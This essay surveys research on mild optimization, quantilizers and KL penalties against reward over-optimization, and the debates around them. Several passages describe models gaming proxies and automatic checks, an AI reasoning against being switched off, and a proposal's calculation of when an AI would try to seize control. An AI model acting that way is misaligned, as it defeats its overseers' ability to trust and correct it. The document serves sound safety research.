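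A reward model's largest errors may matter more than its typical ones. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

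Their construction makes answers with a reward above some level t more common, so that they occur with probability c/t for a constant c. As t rises, the policy uses such answers less often, but each one counts for more. For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ and c is 10:

| Size of error the policy seeks | Chance under the reference model | Chance under the policy | KL divergence in nats | Increase in average proxy reward |
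|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.1 | About 15 |
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | About 15 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | About 15 |

In the last row, 99.999% of the answers are ordinary, so average quality has hardly changed. The whole gain comes from rare answers with extremely high scores. If the tail fell exponentially instead, with a probability of e^−t of exceeding t, each row would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats, and relying on rare high-scoring answers would not reduce it.

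If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true utility, and the true utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true utility instead grows without limit as developers reduce the penalty. Without independence, the highest-scoring answers may be bad for reasons connected with their high scores.

Quantilizers have the same problem. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among options whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which is how a quantilizer behaves when no options tie at the cutoff. If the errors are independent and have sufficiently heavier tails than the true utility, raising the threshold brings the average true utility back to that of the reference distribution. In this model, the extra optimization is then useless but leaves people no worse off than the reference does.

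Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models for heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) and 16,000 sequences from a chatbot. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, too little to justify diverging from the reference policy by 13 nats.

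This is reassuring about those two models, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs. It doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall in the earlier results. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors and true utility are not independent. They also note that their theorem shows only that bad policies with low divergence exist, not that training will find them. Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed failure by limiting the reward to a fixed range, but this can distort the goal, for example by giving a trading agent the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

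### Staying close to an imitator

Even a tight limit on KL divergence protects people only if the reference model is safe, and in practice that model is a learned imitator of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to the imitator without staying close to the person. Suppose a person would never take some action, but the imitator gives it a 0.1% chance because it can't rule the action out. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person.

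They prove a stronger result for an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the human data and favours simpler ones:

1. Take any explanation of how the person behaves, and any simple event E that hasn't happened yet.
2. Construct a variant that predicts the same behaviour until E happens and then predicts that the person will maximize the proxy.
3. The data so far can't distinguish the variant from the original, since E has never happened.
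4. If the variant needs 20 more bits of program code, the imitator gives it about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the original's weight.
5. An agent can therefore wait for E and then switch to maximizing, at a total cost of about 20 bits, or 14 nats.

The agent incurs this penalty only once, however long it then goes on maximizing. More training data helps only by making new events more complicated to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

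They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and a second copy, trained with reinforcement learning, played a teacher. The teacher received a reward when the student's replies had a positive tone, and its KL divergence from the original Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward each time. Most of the divergence came from the first few replies, because once the silence began, the original model was also likely to continue it.

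With a KL budget of 10 nats, a model can always do something that the reference model does in only one of 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,026 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering with silence. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat teacher and 89% with the 20-nat teacher.

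The experiment confirms that an agent can, with only a small KL penalty, steer an imitator into a simple pattern that people wouldn't follow, but it doesn't confirm the more alarming part of the theory, in which that pattern is a plan for nearly maximal reward. That part also concerns an ideal imitator that nobody could run.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation assigns to it. If three plausible explanations give an action chances of 10%, 5% and 0%, it gets 0%. The probabilities add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. As long as the correct explanation is among the plausible ones, staying close to this reference keeps the agent close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

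### Other ways to measure distance

What a penalty can prevent depends on its formula and on the behaviour it compares. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) replace the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, the average of π(x)/π₀(x) − 1 over the trained policy's choices. If a choice has become 1,000 times as likely, it contributes log 1,000 = 6.9 to the KL average and 999 to the χ² average. The χ² penalty is therefore much larger for the rare choices that a flawed proxy overrates.

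They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the reference policy. If each reward is measured in its own standard deviations, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The bound also applies to quantilizers, whose χ² divergence is 1/q − 1. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy scores are normally distributed. Keeping the top half of the answers raises the proxy score by 0.8 standard deviations, and the square root is 0.6, so the true reward must rise by at least 0.25 standard deviations. Keeping only the top 1% raises the proxy score by 2.7 standard deviations, but the square root is then 6.0, so the bound no longer guarantees that the true reward rises.

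Laidlaw and colleagues also base the penalty on how often the two policies visit each situation and take each action there, which resembles Kosoy's quantilal control. The usual penalty compares only how the policies act in each situation. The change matters if small differences in action add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for instance, giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changes the actions but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

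The table gives median true rewards over five training runs, with the best penalty size for each method. Higher is better, and the figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands:

| Training | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
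| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | Same as on actions |

All the penalties prevented the collapse that occurred when the proxy was optimized without one. In glucose control, penalties that compared actions did no better than the reference policy, but penalties that compared situations did much better. For the chatbot, which gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent. The advantage of χ² over KL there is only 0.13, less than the variation between KL runs. The table somewhat overstates how well every method would do in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty size using the true reward, which designers normally can't see.

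### How many answers to draw

Best-of-n sampling has only one setting, n, but a bad choice can waste the reward model's information. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which the shortfall from the best policy is at least proportional to √(n × ε²), up to a maximum, where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error. When ε = 0.05, √(n × ε²) reaches 1 at n = 400. In these cases, the reward model overrates a bad answer, which is more likely to appear among the samples as n grows.

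Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues study two softer variants of best-of-n in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). Soft best-of-n picks among the n answers at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with their scores. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers and returns the highest-scoring one. If the proxy scores are evenly spread, Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of the most efficient tradeoff between reward and KL divergence, which makes it a low-compute substitute for training with a KL penalty.

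They also state a theorem that any bounded true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. This can't be right as written. Suppose answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score are good, as are those in the top 0.1%, and all others are bad. The chance that best-of-n picks a good answer is 40% with one draw, 61% with three, 5% with 50 and 99% with 5,000. It rises, falls and rises again, much like the AI Safety Camp team's "rollercoaster". Guaranteeing at most one turning point requires an additional condition, such as true quality changing direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

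When true reward has a single peak, Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm can find it, using a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. In a synthetic test, they made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. The best setting of soft best-of-n gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 draws. In a more realistic test with small learned reward models, true reward again rose and then fell in some runs, and the right setting avoided the fall. When optimizing a proxy always lowered true reward, the best setting ignored the proxy and sampled from the reference model.

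Aouad and colleagues relate the right amount of optimization to the amount of preference data. In their model, the achievable gain grows with

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It implies that K should grow with log M. To support twice the divergence, developers would have to square the number of comparisons, from 300,000 to 90 billion, and the gain would rise by only 41%.

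This is close to the kind of rule Gillen wanted. But the theory assumes that true rewards are normally distributed, and so have light tails. The theory and the tests also both concern the average gain, so they don't bound the chance of a rare disaster.

### Whether current training still uses the penalty

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models had a KL penalty in their training. That is no longer a safe assumption. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, originally included the penalty but that recent work sometimes omits it. It cites the 2025 reports on the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as examples. These show that some developers have dropped the penalty, but not how many have, or whether companies that don't publish their methods still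 use it.

Part of the reason may be that the proxies have changed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in reinforcement learning for language models from models of human preference to verifiable rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training can run much longer on such rewards. If a check is reliable, holding the model close to its starting point mainly limits what it can learn.

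*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a model could pass an automatic check either by solving a problem or by exploiting the check. In one condition, training without a KL penalty made exploits rarer. A strong KL penalty removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 98% to 82%, because it held the model to its original mixture of honest solutions and exploits. In other conditions, training without the penalty led the model to use only exploits. The penalty therefore helps when the original mixture is better than the one that unpenalized training would reach.

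For tasks whose results can't be reliably checked, Baldo and colleagues repair the proxy during training. A language model looks for undesirable behaviour that the reward model seems to reward, and writes a specific penalty for it. In counselling and creative writing, this allowed longer training before quality declined. The method removes errors that somebody has noticed, but not the unnoticed errors that mild optimization is meant to protect against.

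Developers who keep the penalty can also weaken it by resetting the reference model. If they train in stages and penalize each stage only for moving away from the previous one, the limits accumulate. With the same reward and the same β in each of k stages, and if each stage reaches its optimum, the result is

π₀(x) exp(k × r(x)/β) / Z.

Ten stages with β = 0.1 thus end at the same point as a single stage with β = 0.01. The forum commenter who compared the penalty to quantilization also raised this possibility and noted that the outputs could remain sensible while the safety benefit disappeared. Some training algorithms also limit how far the model moves in each update, which slows the change but doesn't limit its total size.

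### From answers to agents

Most of these experiments look at single answers and measure average reward. An outcome worth −1,000 with a probability of one in a million lowers the average by only 0.001, so such tests would miss the rare disasters that a quantilizer is meant to limit. The experiments do show that over-optimization of learned proxies is repeatable, and that a KL penalty alone doesn't reliably prevent it.

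For agents that take many steps, the total divergence matters more than the divergence per step. An average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over 100,000 tokens. With that much divergence, a model could always follow a course of action that the reference model would follow less than once in 10⁴³ attempts. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost none of the possible penalties on action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward over a long task. They expect the difference between penalizing actions and penalizing situations to become important as developers train language models to use tools and hold long conversations.

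None of the experiments tests whether an agent will build a program that optimizes harder than it does. The usual KL penalty covers the text the model produces, not what a program does after the model launches it. If the reference model starts an automated search for high-scoring solutions in one coding session out of 1,000, an agent that always starts one has a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats from the reference model, however hard the search optimizes. A penalty on situations could count the program's effects if the designers' description of a situation includes them.

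The penalty's effect on self-modification is uncertain for a different reason. Average reward minus a KL penalty is a concave score on distributions, so it is an infrafunction in Appel's sense, and an agent with this score as its goal could have a reason to keep randomizing. But a model can do well on the score in training without adopting it as a goal. Developers no longer apply the penalty after training, and these results don't show that the model would restore it in a successor.

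## Disagreements over whether mild optimization is useful

A mild agent that works as intended may still not be worth building. It might be too weak for the problems people most want solved, or its developers might loosen its limits to get more out of it. Alex Turner thinks designers wouldn't need such limits if they stopped building agents that optimize against an evaluator. Even people who favour mild optimization disagree about whether to rely on it for a few years or permanently.

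### Whether a mild agent can do enough

A 0.01-quantilizer applies log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of optimization. Jeremy Gillen suggests that if the reference distribution describes human actions, a 0.001-quantilizer is roughly as intelligent as the smartest person in 1,000, so a 0.01-quantilizer would be like the smartest in 100. He warns against trusting this comparison too far, because it leaves out how general an agent's abilities are.

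The best of 100 people can do many jobs well, but people hope that very capable AI will solve problems nobody has solved. The table shows what happens as success becomes rarer in the reference distribution, assuming that the proxy ranks every success above every failure:

| Share of reference attempts that succeed | Chance that a 0.01-quantilizer succeeds | q needed to succeed every time |
|---|---|---|
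| 1 in 10 | 100% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.000001 |
| None | 0% | No q is small enough |

Arbital's entry on mild optimization raises the same problem for long-term results. If good long-run outcomes are very unlikely given the status quo, a quantilizer will probably choose policies that fall short of them. The quantilizer's rule suits a world in which an opponent can make any unlikely outcome terrible, so it limits a cure for cancer as strictly as a coup if people are equally unlikely to bring about either.

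Repeated attempts don't generally get around this. If one reference attempt in a million succeeds, 10,000 runs of a 0.01-quantilizer have a 63% chance of at least one success. But each run can have 100 times the expected hidden harm of a reference attempt, so together the runs can have a million times the expected hidden harm of one reference attempt, as much as a single run at q = 0.000001. Repetition is safer when an attempt has no effect until someone uses the result. For instance, a computer can check 10,000 attempted proofs, and people can discard the ones that fail.

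Gillen has a more modest use in mind, an assistant for alignment research that works on fairly simple goals and subproblems. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives a general argument for such limits. An AI with a limited goal doesn't need to be as powerful as possible. If users can choose a single task that is valuable enough, finding an adequately safe way to do it might be simpler than identifying everything humans value.

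Small steps can also add up to something nobody in the reference distribution would produce. Suppose a project has ten independent steps, and a 0.01-quantilizer does each one as well as the best of 100 people. Only one person in 10²⁰ would do that well at all ten. The limit on each step doesn't cover harms that arise from the combination, so the project's safety depends on people checking how the steps fit together.

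James Payor doubted that such an assistant would help much. In *Thinking about maximization and corrigibility* (2023), he wrote that he hadn't seen alignment researchers say that an AI "research buddy" would remove their main obstacle. He could imagine unthreatening systems that prove theorems, formalize arguments, or brainstorm and discard ideas. But he thought the best human work on alignment involves thinking very deeply and trying new ways to divide up the problem, and even that work didn't yet look like solving it. He couldn't see how a safe AI could replace this open-ended, goal-directed thinking, or even add much to it. An agent that only solves subproblems would still leave people to find the right ones, which may be the hard part.

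AI systems can do far more research now than when Payor wrote, which weakens his claim about what assistants can contribute. This progress doesn't settle the dispute, because developers didn't derive these systems' limits from a bound like Gillen's. A strong language model could serve as the reference distribution, and a quantilizer would need less selection to find good work. But the quantilizer's safety guarantee is relative to that model, so the designers would first have to show that the model was acceptably safe.

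### The pressure to raise the setting

Abram Demski, discussing a list of reasons to be pessimistic about impact measures, accepted that one of them also applies to mild optimization. The objection was that if people can build powerful AI but can't align it, the first person to set the aggressiveness too high, or to discard the measure altogether, "ends the game". Demski considers it a bad situation when people have a slider with "safety" at one end and "capability" at the other, and everything depends on their setting it close enough to safety.

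A commenter on Gillen's proposal explained how even careful developers might let an agent optimize too hard. Each small increase brings some benefit and does little additional damage, so they would keep going and recognize the dangerous threshold only after crossing it. Suppose an AI has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster this year, and its developers halve q every year, which in the worst case doubles the risk each time. After ten years, the annual risk is just over 1%, but there is a 99% chance that no disaster has happened yet, in which case anyone judging the policy by its safety record would see no reason to stop.

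How much developers gain from a smaller q depends on the task. If proxy scores are spread evenly, further reductions in q soon add almost nothing. In other tasks, the best results are rare and extremely valuable. If the best idea in 1,000 is worth ten times as much as the best in 100, each reduction in q adds more value than the last. Research may well be like this, in which case developers would feel the most pressure to lower q in the tasks where a mild agent is least able to compete.

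Competition adds to the pressure to optimize harder. Turner has answered the argument that an AI which doesn't search for the best plan will lose a fair fight, such as economic competition between equally capable agents with equal resources, against one that does. Turner thinks the AI that searches all possible plans is the one at a disadvantage, because it must also protect its own goal from the loopholes its search finds, and so wastes effort working against itself. This is a good reply to someone who recommends unlimited search, but it gives a developer little reason to keep q at 0.01 if a competitor at 0.005 would find more good plans and hardly any more loopholes.

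Gillen's method replaces the slider with a setting derived from the proxy's measured error. When the commenter said that people would be tempted to optimize harder, Gillen agreed that this was a problem but saw "a slight benefit" over earlier quantilizers. He hoped people would be less tempted to change a setting that nobody had chosen by hand.

The advantage holds for a developer who believes the theory. In the earlier example of Taylor's simpler bound, where the proxy's average error is at most 0.005, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the proxy score slightly but cuts the guaranteed true utility from 0.90 to 0.495. A developer who cares about the guarantee would choose not to lower q out of self-interest.

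However, developers can watch the proxy score rise, while the guarantee describes a worst case that may never happen. If they lower q and nothing goes wrong, they may conclude that the bound was too strict. They can also keep the formula but change the measurement. If they test the proxy on easier cases and the error limit falls from 0.005 to 0.0002, the best q under the formula falls from 0.1 to 0.02, and the company could truthfully say that it had followed the rule.

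The formula also gives the best q for whatever the developer counts as true utility. A company that gets all the profit from harder optimization but suffers only part of the damage from a disaster would calculate a smaller q than the public would want.

A setting derived from the proxy's error is therefore harder to tamper with only if someone other than the developer measures that error. That would still be an improvement, because outsiders can test a proxy on cases its developers haven't seen, but they have no way to test where a slider should be set. The commenter concluded that people would also have to coordinate to limit how much optimization they build into AI.

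### Whether an agent has to optimize against an evaluator

Mild optimization limits how hard an agent searches for plans that score well. Turner and Garrett Baker argued in 2022 that designers shouldn't build an agent whose aim is a high score in the first place. They criticized two designs that give the agent an incentive to find plans that exploit errors in the evaluation. In one, an "actor" proposes plans and is motivated to get high marks from a "grader". In the other, the agent searches all possible plans for the one with the highest utility.

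They illustrate this with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would *evaluate* as working hard and behaving well. At first, both versions act the same. But as the second gets smarter, he finds flaws in his mother's judgement. For instance, she has a crush on the gym teacher, so she gives slightly better marks to plans that involve the gym teacher. Eventually he might find that she gives a mark of 10 million, instead of the usual 8 or 9, if he scribbles strange symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at a certain angle. The first version has no reason to look for such tricks, because they wouldn't help him work hard.

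Turner and Baker note that simple goals don't remove the problem, because even a grader for petting dogs or playing tic-tac-toe would have flaws that a superintelligent actor could find and exploit. They think this suggests that the difficulty comes from the design rather than from the complexity of human values.

They therefore doubted that weakening the search was the right remedy. A satisficer that picks at random among plans above a high threshold might still build a malign superintelligence. They also asked what reference distribution a quantilizer should use and where its threshold should be. If an agent's task is to make diamonds and every possible plan is equally likely under the reference distribution, there may be no threshold above which most plans really produce a lot of diamonds.

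Gillen answered that the reference distribution should be a model of human behaviour, or at least contain policies whose outcomes people can evaluate. The measured reliability of the proxy then determines the threshold. He conceded that a uniform distribution over plans would work badly, and said designers should avoid it. Useful plans would be so rare that the agent would need an enormous amount of optimization to find one. It would therefore need an extremely good error bound, which would be hard to get for such a distribution.

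Gillen also wrote at first that any useful agent must internally do something equivalent to optimizing against a grader, and that Turner and Baker had offered no concrete alternative. Turner replied that having a grader is different from wanting high grades. Someone who compares a few plans for the afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluation. If they only wanted the evaluation to come out high, they would happily accept a plan that tricked them into expecting fun. Turner also pointed to later posts that described an alternative. Gillen said he had misunderstood and would remove the paragraph.

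In Turner's alternative, values are influences on decisions. A person who values candy has many small habits, such as reaching for candy when they see it or planning to buy some when they are hungry. These habits don't have to be perfect, and deleting one of them wouldn't stop the person from valuing candy. He sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds in this way:

1. It starts with a plan to do nothing.
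2. It generates five possible changes to the plan.
3. It adopts the first one that it predicts will lead to more diamonds.
4. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement.

The agent also applies its values to its own thinking. It can predict that imagining a malign superintelligence in detail might persuade it to do something that produces no diamonds, so it avoids that line of thought. Turner thinks the optimizer's curse comes in degrees, and that an agent that wants to avoid fooling itself will usually suffer only a mild form of it.

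Gillen suspected that such an agent was similar to a soft optimizer with a more specific structure. Turner resisted the comparison because he didn't equate being good at achieving goals with searching for the highest score. Another commenter suggested that the agent stays close to the kinds of plan it starts from. Turner disagreed, because he thought his agent could consider some very impressive plans. He admitted that he had no good definition of an agent that acts on values in the sense he meant.

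His sketch does contain a search. Choosing one of five random changes can make any particular change at most five times as likely as it was in the model that generated it. Over 20 rounds, these factors can multiply to 5²⁰, or nearly 100 trillion (about 46 bits), and the sketch sets no limit on the number of rounds. A search on this scale can favour plans that look better than they are, even if the agent does not want to be fooled, because selecting for high predictions also selects for errors in those predictions.

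Turner's argument gives a good reason to care about an agent's motives, but a limit on search may still be needed. Gillen's limit doesn't improve the agent's motives, so a designer could use both approaches, though nobody yet knows how to reliably train an agent to have the values Turner describes.

Payor also wanted a different structure, and he thought that quantilizing often just moves the maximization somewhere else. He accepted that maximizing works in some cases. The measure may be very closely tied to what people want, as in theorem proving, or the options may be restricted, as with moves in chess. People may know that the search is too limited to break their assumptions, and he listed quantilization as an example. They may also keep improving the measure to withstand the search, as with the evaluations in a chess engine.

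One proposal Payor criticized was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an AI maximizes a utility function that it is uncertain about and learns from human actions. When someone reaches for the off switch, the AI may learn that it should allow this. But it may instead calculate that it already knows enough about the utility function, or that it would learn more by staying on. Payor considered it "a good and helpful change" to have this AI pick from the best 1% of reasonable human plans, but argued that this helps only to the extent that something safer replaces maximization.

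His example is an AI that must detect computer code for training large language models. It needs a component that understands code very well, and people would probably build one with machine learning. The AI may therefore follow an ordinary human plan and still set up a process that maximizes something. The usefulness of mild optimization then depends on whether mild agents build maximizers, which is unresolved. But training a program to recognize code may be one of the cases where Payor thinks maximizing works, so the example shows that the maximization has moved from the AI to the process it sets up, without showing that this is dangerous. He expected the danger to be much greater if the task was to solve AI alignment.

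Payor hoped for an AI that is corrigible, meaning it accepts correction and shutdown. It would "want" to run only while people understand what it is doing and choose to run it on that basis. If someone reached for the off switch, the AI would take that as evidence that this was no longer true and switch off. It would treat all its optimization as tentative and prefer the safer kinds, possibly including mild optimization. Payor called this far from a coherent plan because he didn't know how to make an AI want such a thing. A commenter added that an AI watching for flaws in its own goals has to reason about alignment, which may itself be dangerous.

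### A temporary aid or a lasting design

Gillen expects to need soft optimization for the first very capable AI, which would then help people find a more lasting solution. Paul Christiano, writing about impact measures, worried that things may go wrong gradually during such a period. People will want AI to help them make policy, negotiate, improve institutions and manage the effects of other AI. As these systems speed up change, people may understand less and less of what is happening and feel unable to stop because they don't trust others to wait. Christiano expected the world to "drift off the rails over the course of a few months or years" without any AI having a larger impact than people intended.

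He acknowledged that people might instead become able to build an AI that quickly transforms everything, but all decide not to. Preventing accidents would then be the main concern. He thought such a situation was unlikely and would be unprecedented.

One reply was that a limit on each agent's impact would slow the drift, particularly if the combined impact of many agents never exceeded the sum of their limits. Such agents might also answer technical questions that help solve alignment. The reply is weaker for quantilizers, because their combined harm can grow much faster than the sum of their limits when one decision makes another more dangerous. Gillen's plan therefore works only if the assistant produces a lasting solution before the drift goes too far.

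Arbital's entry on mild optimization gives mildness a smaller role, as one of several layers of protection. Mildness could take some pressure off the other layers, but the entry advises designers to make every part as flawless as they can, tolerate no known flaws, and never plan to depend on a fallback. Gillen's approach conflicts with this advice because he sees it as a benefit that soft optimization lets designers specify the goal imperfectly. His reason is that nobody can yet specify human values perfectly.

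Demski also regards mild optimization as a backup, and prefers it to impact measures in that role because a slightly wrong impact measure can make an agent's goal worse, and the agent may still optimize very hard for it. He acknowledges that a mild agent could negligently cause a catastrophe that a low-impact agent would try hard to avoid, but considers negligence the easier problem to solve. Simon Fischer has argued that soft optimization can help even with an untrusted AI, because choosing randomly among acceptable answers stops the AI from selecting the one that serves its own goals.

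A lasting commitment to mildness could sacrifice a lot of value if the goal is right. David Althaus defended maximizing in a 2015 essay about people, not AI. He accepted research that associates maximizing with regret and depression, and satisficing with happiness, but argued that many people also care about things besides their own happiness, and that more of some of these things is always better. If 10,000 people are being tortured, he wrote, saving the last 100 is worth as much as saving the first 100. He said people who stop at "good enough" give to ineffective charities and leave important questions unexamined.

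A commenter objected that Althaus's definitions ignored the time and effort that searching takes. A sensible person looks for a better option until the likely gain no longer justifies the effort, which fits neither of Althaus's categories. This is a reason for even a maximizer with the right goal to stop searching sometimes, but it doesn't justify mildness as such. Mildness protects against errors in the goal, so Althaus's argument gets stronger as those errors shrink. This favours a limit that loosens as the proxy improves, like Gillen's, over a permanent one.

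How small the errors need to be depends on whether human values are "fragile", meaning that a future optimized for slightly different values would be nearly worthless by human standards. An essay on value fragility considers whether this requires *extreme* optimization. If the goals are very different from ours, it doesn't, because even a moderate effort to make paperclips creates little that people care about. The amount of optimization matters more when the goals are similar. For example, utilitarians who want to maximize total welfare and those who want to maximize average welfare would both cure a painful disease. But at the limit, maximizing the total could favour an enormous population with lives barely worth living, while maximizing the average could favour a few people with extremely good lives. The essay concludes that the argument depends on optimization being somewhat extreme,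 but leaves open how extreme. Mildness would therefore help most with an AI whose goals are nearly right.

A 2026 proposal relies on limits in what an AI wants. Developers would satisfy an AI's unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources, as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously. The proposal compares these preferences to hunger, which is harmless in people who have enough to eat but may drive them to steal if they don't. Suppose an AI wants a high reward for each task, and developers promise it nearly the maximum for cooperating. If the promised reward is worth 0.99 to the AI, and it is 90% sure that they will keep their promise, it would try to take control only if it thought its chance of success was above 89%.

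The proposal is openly a temporary measure. A vastly more powerful AI might be nearly certain of success. The AI might also become lazy, or have other preferences that are harder to satisfy. If 90% of its motivation is a desire for reward and 10% is a desire for long-term power, the second may determine its behavior once the first is satisfied. According to the proposal, the approach is most promising for early systems that mostly want to help, since a guaranteed reward could free them to do honest safety research that people find hard to check.

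An essay on "restraint" argues instead for a lasting limit. Under its proposal, AI systems could pursue limited goals, such as finding a cure for cancer, but not goals that always benefit from more scale, such as maximizing profit. The aim is to prevent any single set of values from dominating the future, including values that seem good today. On this view, mildness would still be necessary after alignment is solved, because a perfectly obedient AI could give one person or company control over everyone else.

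In response to the worry about competition, the essay argues that restrained systems would still sell because most customers don't want to take over the world. It also suggests that enough restrained AIs might be able to stop an unrestrained one, provided that they object strongly enough to being dominated. It acknowledges that this would probably take more AIs if they were restrained than if they were aligned.

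A commenter asked whether someone could build one restrained AI to write a detailed plan for maximizing profit and another to carry out whatever the plan contains. Each would have a limited task, but together they would pursue the unlimited goal that the rule was meant to exclude. A lasting rule would have to cover such combinations as well as individual systems.
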